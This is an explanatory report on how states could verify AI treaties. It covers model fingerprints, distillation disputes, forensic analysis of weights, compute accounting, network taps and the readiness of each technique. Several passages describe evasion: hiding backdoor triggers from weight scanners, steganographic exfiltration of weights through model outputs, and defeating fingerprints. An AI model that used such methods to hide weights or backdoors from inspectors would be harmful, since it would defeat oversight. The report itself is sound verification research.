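| Zeng and colleagues | Weights of both models | 10 of 10 derivatives | None among 4 unrelated models |
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights of both models | 69 of 69 pairs | Exact rate, set by the verifier (first version) |
| Gao and colleagues | Text from both models | Detects changes, not descent | 5 per cent |
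| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Token probabilities and the training order | All but six of more than 40, at p ≤ 10^−8 | Exact rate, set by the verifier |
| Instructional fingerprints | Replies to secret prompts | 0 to 40 per cent after fine-tuning | Depends on the planted answers |
| *WoE Wrote It?* | Text and the weights of the watermarked teacher | About 80 per cent of distilled students' texts | 1.3 to 1.4 per cent |

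### The distillation accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training models on answers from its model Claude, a practice known as distillation. It cited more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Rowe, 2026, *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*). In June it made a similar accusation against operators it linked to Alibaba. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, write that Alibaba had not responded to their request for comment. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that the allegations were an attempt to hold back China's progress and that distillation is a widely used technique.

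Governments then took up the dispute. In July researchers said that US claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model lacked evidence (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). Days later, Beijing accused US companies of training on the output of Chinese models (Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026). In September several US agencies issued an advisory about "industrial-scale" distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). At the end of the month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

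Account records such as Anthropic's can show that somebody collected a large number of answers, but not that a particular model was trained on them. The accuser also holds the records, so a rival has to trust that they are genuine. Examining the student model might not settle the question either, because the answers could be a tiny part of its training data. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 1.6 × 10^10 tokens, about a thousandth of the 1.5 × 10^13 tokens used to train the model in the opening example.

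### Showing a match without showing the weights

The strongest tests need the weights of both models, so an accuser could be tempted to invent a suspicion just to see a rival's model. To keep the weights private, Zeng and colleagues have each developer compute its own model's fingerprint and turn it into a picture. Models with a common ancestor produce similar pictures. The developer publishes the picture with a zero-knowledge proof that it came from the model's weights.

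*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a string of bits instead. The fingerprint is a list of numbers that describes how a model refuses harmful requests, and each bit records which side of a random plane the list falls on. Unlike an ordinary hash, the string changes only a little when the fingerprint does. The strings for two fingerprints 18 degrees apart differ in about 10 per cent of their bits, while those for unrelated fingerprints, which are about 90 degrees apart, differ in about half. A zero-knowledge proof again shows that the developer calculated the string correctly.

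As with proofs of inference, either proof must refer to the committed weights of the model in use. Alternatively, both states could load their weights into a jointly guarded enclave, which would run the test of Zhu and colleagues and release only the p-value.

### What a negative result is worth

A match with a p-value of 10^−100 is strong evidence that two models share an origin, but the absence of a match is much weaker evidence that they don't. A test can also fail to find a match because one model was distilled from the other, the sample was too small, or the operator suppressed the fingerprint.

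It also covers only the models that the verifier thought to compare. If states registered a fingerprint for every large model they trained, a verifier could check each new model against the register and detect any that was built on a declared one. But a state that wanted to evade a ceiling on computation would build on an undeclared model, and the verifier would have no fingerprint to compare the new model with.

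## What do finished weights reveal about how a model was trained?

A fingerprint test compares two models, so a verifier that has only the prover's finished weights must instead look for traces that training left in them. The verifier would want to know how much computation the training run used, which data went into it and what procedure the developer followed.

### How much computation?

A verifier applying the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D can count the weights, N, but the file doesn't record the number of training tokens, D. A model with 70 billion weights takes about 5.9 × 10^23 operations to train on 1.4 trillion tokens and about 6.3 × 10^24 on 15 trillion. At two bytes per weight, the file is 140 gigabytes in both cases. The gap between real models can be larger. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) lists Pythia-6.9B, trained on 300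 billion tokens, and Qwen3-8B, trained on about 36 trillion. By the same rule, Qwen3-8B took roughly 140 times as many operations to train.

Regulators therefore rely on information from outside the weights. The European Commission (2025) lets developers estimate training computation from either the hardware or the architecture. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports two of the Commission's examples. Training a model with 3.8 billion weights on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 operations, and 370,000 hours on H100 chips amount to 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The token count and the chip-hours both come from the developer's records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that chips attach a receipt to each intermediate result, so that a verifier could add up the operations back to the random starting weights.

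Without such receipts, the verifier could try to infer the number of tokens from how well the model predicts text. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that gives the loss for a particular number of weights and tokens. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) fits this one to the Pythia models:

loss = [(4.74 × 10^19 / N)^(0.045/0.399) + 7.63 × 10^10 / D]^0.399

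A verifier that knows N and measures the loss can solve for D. For a model with 7 billion weights, the formula gives:

| Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|
| 100 billion | 2.8339 |
| 200 billion | 2.8019 |
| 10 trillion | 2.7700 |
| 20 trillion | 2.7697 |

Doubling the training data from 100 to 200 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.032, which is easy to measure, but doubling it from 10 to 20 trillion lowers the loss by only 0.0003. At that scale, a measurement error of 0.0003 would change the estimated computation by a factor of two. The runs used to derive the formula also went no higher than about 206 billion tokens.

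A more basic problem is that a scaling law describes only one way of training. Better algorithms reach the same loss with fewer tokens, so the verifier would overestimate the computation and might accuse an honest prover. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain finds that scores on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, rise by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training computation above 10^24 operations. He also finds that recent models such as Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1 outperform older ones. A verifier that attributed a 12-point gain from better methods to extra training would overestimate the computation tenfold.

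When a model is trained with distillation or synthetic data, part of the computation happens in another model. If a teacher with 10^12 weights generates 10^12 tokens for a student, generation alone takes about 2 × 10^24 operations, which the student's 6 × N × D does not include. A scaling law might still reveal a gross understatement. If a state declared 10^24 operations for the model in the opening example, that would imply training on only about 170 billion tokens, and the state would have to explain why the model's loss was unusually low.

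*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* also proposes a different way to estimate how long a model was trained, by measuring how much quantisation damages it. The idea is that a long-trained model depends on finer differences between its weights, so rounding them does more damage. In the fitted formula, doubling the number of training tokens increases the damage by about 44 per cent, however long the run has already been. Quantising a 7-billion-weight model to 4 bits should raise its loss by 0.2 after 4.5 trillion tokens and by 0.5 after 18 trillion. This would be useful because the loss before quantisation barely changes over that range.

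Unfortunately, the damage from quantization seems to depend on the training schedule rather than the length of the run. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) examined hundreds of checkpoints from six open projects, with models of up to 32 billion weights and training runs of up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, one of the six, the damage stayed almost level for some 10 trillion tokens, then rose sharply when the developers reduced the step size at the end of the run. In the paper's own experiments, runs of 10 to 100 billion tokens ended with similar damage. Averaging several checkpoints reduced the damage. A prover could therefore pick a schedule that makes a long run look short.

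Simple statistics of the weights are no more promising. The Weibull paper fits a curve to the distribution of weights and finds that, in one class of components, most of the distribution stays close to its initial shape throughout training. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes a language model that correctly inferred how many training steps some small networks had taken. Such networks can contain a running average that keeps nine tenths of its old value at each step, so a value near 0.729 (0.9^3) suggests three steps. After 100 steps almost none of the starting value remains, and large language models generally don't contain these averages.

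### Which data?

Membership inference means trying to determine whether a particular document was in a model's training data. The simplest test flags documents on which the model has a low loss. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that this gives many false positives because some documents are easy for any model to predict. Stronger tests compare the model's loss on a document with that of reference models that were not trained on it.

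Researchers often report the AUC, which is the probability that a test ranks a random training document above a random document that wasn't used in training. Guessing gives 0.5. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025) so that they could run one of the strongest known tests with 128 reference models at a time. On models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, trained once on a normal amount of data, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70. For one small model, it rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when they halved the amount of data and trained on it twice.

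These results are probably weak because a model can store little about any one document. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much better the trained models could compress them. The total amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, the model with 10^12 weights could memorise 0.24 bits for each of its 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens, or about 150 bytes for a paper of 5,000 tokens. The total stops rising once the model is full, so it can't be used to work out the number of training tokens either.

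The same group predicts that tests based on loss become no better than guessing at about 100 tokens per weight. The opening model has only 15, but the group found that the test was already only slightly better than guessing at about 7. In that experiment, the group trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on 171 million short texts, and the test scored 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran the best-controlled experiment so far. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model, starting from the official checkpoint and keeping the official data order. They paired 7,814 documents with others of similar length, source and difficulty, then picked one from each pair at random to replace a piece of the official data. The developer's own run, which did not include these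 documents, served as the ideal reference. The results below are for documents that were new to the model and appeared once in the repeated training.

| Reference the verifier has | AUC for a single document | Pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 at best | Not reported |
| The checkpoint from before this stage | 0.60 | 87 |
| A run on the same data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
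| The same run without the documents | 0.767 | 13 |

Even with the ideal reference, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unused documents caught only 3.8 per cent of the used ones. If 1 in 500 suspected documents had been in the training data, more than 99 per cent of flags at that threshold would be wrong. Repetition made detection much easier, and the test caught 79 per cent of papers that the model had been trained on eight times. Further training made it harder, with documents from early in the stage keeping at most 21 per cent of their initial effect by the end.

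The last column is more encouraging, because a treaty would ban a body of material rather than a single paper. The column assumes an 80 per cent chance of detection and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, but that false-alarm rate is much too high for an accusation between states. With the effect sizes Banaei and colleagues report, a 95 per cent chance of detection and a false-alarm rate of one in a million would take about 80 pairs with the ideal reference and about 560 with the earlier checkpoint. A few thousand papers on enhancing viruses would be enough with either reference.

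The verifier also needs similar documents that the prover certainly did not use. Without them, the verifier can mistake familiarity with a subject for use of particular papers. In the experiment, scientific papers that the model never saw became more predictable by 0.042 units per token, because it had trained on other papers from the same source. Papers in the training data gained only a further 0.023. A state that trained on ordinary virology could therefore appear to have trained on the forbidden papers. Unpublished papers on the same subject would make the best comparison.

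Some methods try to recover the training data instead of testing documents one by one. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, start with a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. They search a public collection for documents whose gradients, added together, point from the first set of weights towards the second. On a news-classification task, a new model trained on 1,000 selected documents reached 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 66 per cent for random documents and 88 per cent for the real training data.

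The program had found good substitutes for the original documents, none of which were in the collection. For a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the selected texts were barely closer to the originals than random texts were, with a distance of 1.329 compared with 1.331. As with the forged batches in training logs, different data can have much the same effect on the weights.

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates only the proportions of the mixture. It averages the two sets of weights in different ratios to imitate the missing checkpoints, then measures how strongly sample texts from each category would have pulled the model along that path. Across 40 mixtures from each of four datasets, the estimated shares were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, both small models. Guessing equal shares would have been off by 15.4. The verifier must already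 know the possible categories, and errors this large would hide a forbidden category that made up 1 per cent of the data.

Weights can occasionally show that something was absent from the training data. A language model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and if the token never appears in training, the overall size of those numbers stays near its starting value. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, found exactly 13 such lists among those for the 256 single-byte tokens in each of four open models, and they belonged to the 13 bytes that cannot occur in valid text. For tokens that did appear, size indicated frequency only to within an order of magnitude, and in two of the models the relationship broke down early. Treaty inspectors could use this method to check a claim that a model never trained on a rare script, provided that nobody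 had reset the numbers afterwards, but they could not use it to detect training on forbidden papers written in ordinary words.

### What procedure?

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers, can leave a pattern that a verifier can detect by comparing the finished weights with those from before that stage. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it leaves more than 70 per cent of the weights unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, changes weights throughout the model. Finding this pattern could contradict a developer's claim to have used no reinforcement learning. But *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the pattern mainly to training on text close to what the model would already write, which is possible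 without rewards. A prover could also remove the pattern by adding a tiny random change to every weight.

An earlier checkpoint also helps detect distillation. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* calls it quite difficult to tell from one model alone whether it had a teacher. It is more tractable to compare the model with an older version and ask whether a teacher contributed to the changes since then. A verifier with only text from the suspected teacher and student could use the method in *Leave It to the Experts* (2025), which trains a small mixture-of-experts imitation of each model and compares how the two imitations route tokens.

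A verifier may also want to know whether anyone has removed a model's safety training since its inspection. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) describes an audit that looks for edits that stop a model from refusing harmful requests, by comparing the model's weights and activations with those of a trusted earlier version. On model families not used to set its threshold, the audit wrongly flagged 11 per cent of harmless edits, so the paper recommends that a person review each flag.

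Hidden passwords and other back doors are harder to find, though scanners for them exist. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose back doors produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about 20 per cent. A password that unlocks a broad ability also produces no fixed output for such a scanner to detect.

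That scanner has to run the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows that the weights alone can reveal part of the trigger phrase, without any data or any prior reason to suspect a back door. But an attacker who knows the method can evade it, and a state planting a password would prepare to do so. When such an attacker confined the changes to layers the method doesn't scan and disguised the rest, the method found the trigger in none of 16 models. In the eight models where the disguise was random noise, the back door still worked every time.

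### Using the evidence under an agreement

Most of the stronger tests need an earlier checkpoint as well as the finished weights, and the prover chooses which checkpoint to supply. It could supply one from after the forbidden stage and claim that it was the starting point. Commitments made during the run would prevent this, so forensic tests work better alongside a training transcript than as a replacement for one.

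A rival would refuse to hand over either set of weights, so the tests would have to run in a secure enclave or on a jointly guarded machine. An estimate of the data mixture accurate enough to expose a false declaration would also reveal the training recipe, so the program should report only whether its estimate matches the declaration within an agreed margin.

The verifier would have to keep its unpublished comparison papers secret, because if the prover trained on them too, the difference between the two groups would disappear.

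As with tests of descent, a positive finding is much more useful than a clean result. If 80 pairs of papers point to forbidden data, or if three quarters of the weights have not changed during what the prover declared to be supervised fine-tuning, the verifier has a specific reason to demand an inspection or a rerun of particular segments.

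## How would the techniques work together with inspections?

A state that passes every test on its declared model may still have trained another model elsewhere, and none of the techniques so far can rule that out. To rule it out, the verifier needs to know where the state's AI chips are and what they have been used for.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting compares the time that a site's chips were available with the time that the declared work explains. Suppose a data centre has 30,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second at most. Over 100 days it has 72 million chip-hours. The state declares the training run from the opening example, with 9 × 10^25 operations. Baker and colleagues calculate the time that such a run explains as

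chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the program achieves. At 40 per cent, the run explains 62.5 million chip-hours. The prover must explain the other 9.5 million with users' requests, tests, repairs and idle time.

The weak point is the utilisation, which can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent. If the verifier assumes 40 per cent but the prover secretly achieves 50, the declared run takes only 50 million chip-hours, leaving 12.5 million for a hidden run of about 2 × 10^25 operations. If the verifier assumes 50 per cent, an honest state that achieves 40 will seem to be hiding something. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming an efficient program and helping honest provers match its efficiency, though they acknowledge that this would transfer technology to a rival.

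Power meters provide a second estimate of how much computation the chips performed. The verifier can multiply the energy used by the number of operations a chip performs per unit of energy, though this number depends on the type of work and even on the temperature. The verifier can also check whether power use rises and falls as expected for the declared work. Inspectors would have to look for unmetered cables and generators.

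*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya's working draft, adds a check on memory. The verifier fills a machine's spare memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it within a time limit. A machine that returns them all in time has no room for a second model, provided it can't fetch the data from another machine just as quickly. Filling the fast memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives hours.

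### One request through Cankaya's architecture

Accounting also requires a perimeter, a guarded boundary around a group of chips. Data can cross it only on monitored cables, each with a network tap that copies the traffic. A perimeter can enclose as few as several hundred chips when they process users' requests. For training, it may have to enclose the whole cluster, unless the taps can handle the much faster links inside the cluster.

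The draft follows a single user's request through the system:

1. The request enters the perimeter and the answer leaves it. The tap hashes all the traffic in groups of packets, without identifying where any request begins or ends.
2. The hashes leave the site on an optical fibre. A splitter gives the prover a copy, and the prover recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
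3. The prover keeps the traffic itself and writes a manifest, a list that matches groups of hashes to particular requests. It also records the model, software and batch size for each one.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to a guarded room in the prover's data centre.
5. The prover supplies the matching traffic to three small, isolated computer clusters in that room. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last.
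6. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes, re-executes the request, and screens it for unapproved models and forbidden uses.
7. If all three reach the same verdict, it goes to both sides. When nothing is wrong, the verdict may contain only the hashes that the verifier picked.

If the prover cannot supply matching traffic, it fails the check outright. If the rerun gives a different answer, an investigation begins. An investigation also begins if the clusters disagree, and in that case no verdict leaves the room. The verifier's cluster could disagree on purpose to leak one bit of secret information, so the two sides have to agree on a limit for such disagreements.

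In this design, the two sides share only optical parts, such as splitters made of fused glass strands, which both can examine under a microscope, so they don't need a chip that both must trust. The tap could hide messages in the timing of its signals, so the prover's own equipment receives the hashes and sends them on at regular or random intervals. A second splitter lets the verifier's equipment check that the hashes have not changed.

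The verifier does not need to trust the AI chips that do the reruns. A small, simple device that the verifier does trust gives each chip the inputs but not the prover's claimed output, so a corrupted chip cannot just copy the expected answer. The device then compares the chip's result with the claimed output. However, if the prover's chips and the checking chips contain the same hidden function, both could produce the same false result.

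The draft proposes replacing the guarded room with zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical. It calculates that 100 proving chips in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 requests a day for a model with 13 billion weights. A day without failures would show with 95 per cent confidence that less than 0.028 per cent of requests broke the rules. That figure covers only the requests the taps recorded, so it still depends on the perimeter.

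### What the taps can and cannot stop

In June 2026 Cankaya and colleagues published a detailed design for the device at the perimeter, but they have not built the hardware. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips could send out 40 gigabytes a second, about 8,000 times as much. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, though, because programmable chips already on sale could hash that much traffic, and other researchers have built devices that clean up traffic at 100 gigabits a second.

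Storage also looks affordable. In the worst case considered, the prover would keep 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year on drives costing about €22.5 million, estimated at less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre.

If each hash covered only one token, a verifier could identify the token by hashing all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend that each hash cover at least ten tokens, or about a hundred packets.

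Hidden messages in permitted traffic are the harder problem. Packets contain fields that the sender can fill freely, so the device overwrites them with random numbers that the two sides generate together. It also sends packets on a fixed schedule. But if the verifier tolerates small rounding differences, a prover can hide information in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the hidden information at 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

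Exact re-execution would largely close this channel. Faked hardware failures could still carry data, but only about a kilobit a day, and at that rate sending out the same model would take millions of years. The paper sets no limit on hidden messages coming in, and it assumes there is no other route, such as radio signals or the power lines.

The taps make it difficult to get a trained model out of the perimeter, but they do not prevent a forbidden training run. A state could use the model inside the perimeter, or keep it there until it withdraws from the treaty and expels the inspectors. The perimeter therefore also needs compute accounting.

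### Two other layered designs

Cankaya's architecture focuses on declared data centres. Baker and colleagues also consider how to find hidden ones, and propose six layers of verification. Each layer could in principle verify a whole agreement, but each has a different weakness.

| Layer | What it can catch that others may miss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Work inside a chip that produces no outside traffic | The verifier must trust the chips |
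| Network taps | Undeclared data, weights or results that cross a monitored cable | Work that stays between the taps |
| Power meters and other sensors | A second workload inside the perimeter | Small workloads within the margin of error |
| Whistleblowers | An order to falsify records or build a secret site | A small, loyal team |
| Interviews | Contradictions between employees who did not mean to reveal anything | Well-rehearsed lies |
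| National intelligence | Sites and purchases that the state never declared | Evidence that is hard to show to others |

The layers that rely on people need no new technology. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They suggest that relevant employees regularly visit an office that the verifier controls, where each can compare the state's declarations with what they know. All visits would last the same amount of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. The visits become less effective as AI takes over engineering work, because fewer people know enough to expose a violation.

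Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), conclude that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. However, they rate rules on data-centre computation, which would include a limit on training, as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They reach this view even though they assume that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

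Harack and colleagues describe two designs. In one, enclaves on the AI chips commit to the data and code they process. In the other, network hardware commits to all traffic. In both, the prover later sends the data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that the two states build and guard together. Cankaya's draft rules this out. One neutral centre is easier to guard than a room in every data centre, but a single break-in could expose many more secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest running both designs in parallel, so that the evidence does not depend on one type of hardware.

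They consider evidence from staff less suitable as an independent basis for an agreement. That seems better than treating it as a complete layer, because a state can choose who works on a secret project. Staff are most useful for exposing attempts to defeat the other layers, because those attempts usually require engineers, suppliers and guards.

### Three ways round a ceiling on training

Suppose a treaty bans any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

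**A false log.** A state trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations in a declared data centre but submits a transcript for only 9 × 10^25. Compute accounting should detect this. At 40 per cent utilisation, the real run takes about 104 million chip-hours, and the transcript accounts for only 62.5 million. The difference equals running all 30,000 chips for 58 days.

The state could claim that its chips were answering users during those hours. It would then need traffic that matches the hashes from the taps and gives the right answers when rerun. If 40 per cent of the declared chip-hours are false, checking ten at random has a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one false one, provided that the rerun exposes it. A smaller excess is much harder to detect. The earlier gap between 40 and 50 per cent utilisation would hide about a fifth of the permitted computation, so the verifier might have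 to treat the ceiling as accurate only to within that margin.

Suppose a state moves 30,000 chips to an undeclared site. Proofs, taps and meters at its declared sites cannot detect what happens there. The best technical defence is to track chips from the factory to their destruction. If a register lists a million chips and 30,000 are missing, inspectors who ask to see 100 at random have a 95 per cent chance of choosing at least one missing chip. This requires serial numbers that the state can't copy onto other chips.

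Chips that never entered the register are the main remaining danger, whether the state bought them before the treaty or made them secretly. Inspectors may learn of a suspicious building from intelligence agencies, satellite images or suppliers' records. Baker and colleagues note that an underwater data centre would be hard to see from above, but that few companies have built one, so an informant at one of those companies could reveal the project.

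The state could try to stay under the treaty's limit by splitting training into smaller runs. For example, it could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, then start a second run from that model's weights and add another 9 × 10^25. Each run is legal unless the treaty counts the computation used to produce the starting weights. If it does, the verifier should demand a transcript for those weights too. Taps would record the weights' arrival if they came from another site, and a fingerprint test could link the second model to the first if both were declared.

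A state could also split one training run across several sites. If it does 6 × 10^25 operations in unexplained chip-hours at declared sites and another 6 × 10^25 at a secret one, each part is below the 10^26 ceiling but the total exceeds it. Baker and colleagues propose setting the threshold for each type of violation at half the ceiling, here 5 × 10^25, so that either part would count as a violation. This helps only if accounting and intelligence are precise enough to detect amounts that small.

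If declared sites trained one model together, they would have to exchange updates through their taps, and the state would have to explain that traffic. Small sites exempt from monitoring would leave no such record. In the extreme case, where training is spread across thousands of consumer computers, Baker and colleagues expect the layers based on AI chips to fail and only those based on people to still work.

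### When layers fail together

Several layers of verification are much less useful if one attack can defeat them all. Suppose two layers each miss a violation 10 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both miss it 1 per cent of the time. But if there is also a 5 per cent chance that the prover has corrupted a supplier both layers depend on, the chance that both miss it rises to about 6 per cent.

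Shared suppliers are a particular risk for the three clusters in Cankaya's guarded room. The draft requires the clusters to use separately sourced parts and share as little code as possible. Separate sourcing is hard because few companies make advanced AI chips. Only a small sample has to be checked, so the reruns could use slower, simpler processors, which would reduce the dependence on those companies.

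The prover's building is another common point of failure, because the taps, power meters and guarded room all rely on the same guards and cable inspections. A prover that gets an unmonitored cable past them may defeat all three. A neutral data centre protects the analysis from this, but the taps and meters still have to be in the prover's building.

Extra layers at declared sites also don't help to find a secret one. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will choose the route least likely to be detected, so a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. If a verifier already has a 95 per cent chance of catching a false log but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, it should spend any extra money on tracking chips and gathering intelligence.

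## Which techniques are ready, and what is being built?

A state choosing among these techniques would want to know the hardest test each has passed. That could be a calculation on paper, a laboratory demonstration, a pilot on real servers, commercial use or a determined attack by outsiders. Commercial use doesn't prove that a technique is secure, because a product can sell for years before anyone with the skills to break it tries.

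| Technique | Hardest test so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitments | Decades of attack by outsiders | They fix a record but do not show that it is true |
| Secure enclaves | Commercial use; pilot with a Google model | Outsiders have extracted signing keys |
| Network taps | Commercial use outside AI | The version for rival states is a design and a software simulation |
| Re-execution of inference | Live use on untrusted computers; pilot under way | The checker needs the weights |
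| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Laboratory, 400 billion weights | 70 to 95 times the computation |
| Re-execution of training | Laboratory, up to 14 billion weights | The checker needs the weights and data |
| Fingerprints in weights | Laboratory, on dozens of released models | They miss distilled models |
| Planted fingerprints | Laboratory | Operators completely evaded eight of ten schemes |
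| Forensic study of weights | Laboratory | Weak signals without an earlier checkpoint |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of whole training runs | Theory, with a few measured components | Nobody has proved a floating-point backward pass |

Only the hash functions have withstood years of determined attack. Outsiders forged the first training logs within a year of their publication. FlashProve may resist attack better because its Lean proofs cover the protocol itself, but outsiders have been able to look for faults in the code only since 2 November.

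### Two sets of readiness ratings

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. The deployable ones include cloud companies' billing records, rough power monitoring, and programs that recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and traffic. The programs reached 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but that figure comes from cooperative cloud companies, and nobody has systematically tested them on training disguised as other work. Chips that count their own operations still require research. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty most needs, including these counters and cryptographic proofs of training, are the least mature.

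*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a companion paper from September, covers 20 mechanisms for governing models in use. For 15 of them, a major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially. None is adequate against a highly capable state that operates the model itself. A rating of "currently deployable" is therefore weak evidence that a mechanism would work for a treaty, because it reflects whether the technology exists, not whether it withstands attack. The ratings are also one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

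Both papers came out before the zero-knowledge results of autumn 2026, namely the protocol by Liang and colleagues in October and FlashProve and Sable in November. FlashProve fits Ansari's definition of near-term, which is technology that exists but needs two to three years of integration or scaling. Proofs of training still do not fit that definition, because none of these systems proves a training step.

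### The first pilots

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, described its verification work in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, shortly after the "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026. The firm is building a re-computation system on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. The system combines network taps with DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues' method for checking a model's answers despite small rounding differences. Amodo is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and memory wiping.

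The pilot can show whether taps and reruns work together, but its single rack of identical chips is an easy case for DiFR, which became less sensitive when the provider and the checker used different hardware. Rival states might want to do the reruns on chips from different suppliers.

In the other project, the start-up Lucid Computing has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the instruments, has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures. This is the more valuable experiment because developers are poor judges of how their own systems will break. Amodo's post gives no results from either project and does not name the government that funds the red team.

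Public money is otherwise hard to find in this field, which Cankaya describes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* as tiny and short of talent and funding. Cankaya also reports on a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people largely agreed that the first product should be devices added to existing data centres, plus a small checking cluster that can release very little information. The wider subject attracts more interest. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting on 17 May that drew over 100 researchers and engineers to discuss enclaves, zero-knowledge proofs, re-computation and sensors.

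Much of the equipment already exists for other purposes. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to capture and timestamp traffic on its exchange network in Frankfurt, and about 100 US service providers have taps for lawful interception. The missing part is a version that two hostile states could both accept. The draft lists several things that nobody has yet done:

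- Build a device that strips hidden messages from packets using fixed circuits. The most advanced one so far is a reprogrammed network switch.
- Use response times to tell whether data sits in one server's memory or its neighbour's. Local memory should answer in about 100 nanoseconds and remote memory in one to two microseconds, so the difference ought to be measurable.
- Show that passive splitters can copy the fastest links inside a cluster under realistic conditions. Amodo is studying this, and the answer will largely decide whether taps can monitor training quickly and cheaply, or only the traffic at a cluster's edge.

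### How long would it take?

| What would be ready | Published estimate | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled zero-knowledge proofs of training | About 36 months from June 2026 | Dense models only; 13 open problems solved; mostly estimated overheads |
| Verification of data-centre computation | A few years, at most about five | Serious effort by the states involved |
| Chips that count their own operations | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more to spread widely | Leading chip companies do the work |
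| Custom chips for verification | 6 to 10 years | A full cycle of design, checking, manufacture, certification and installation |

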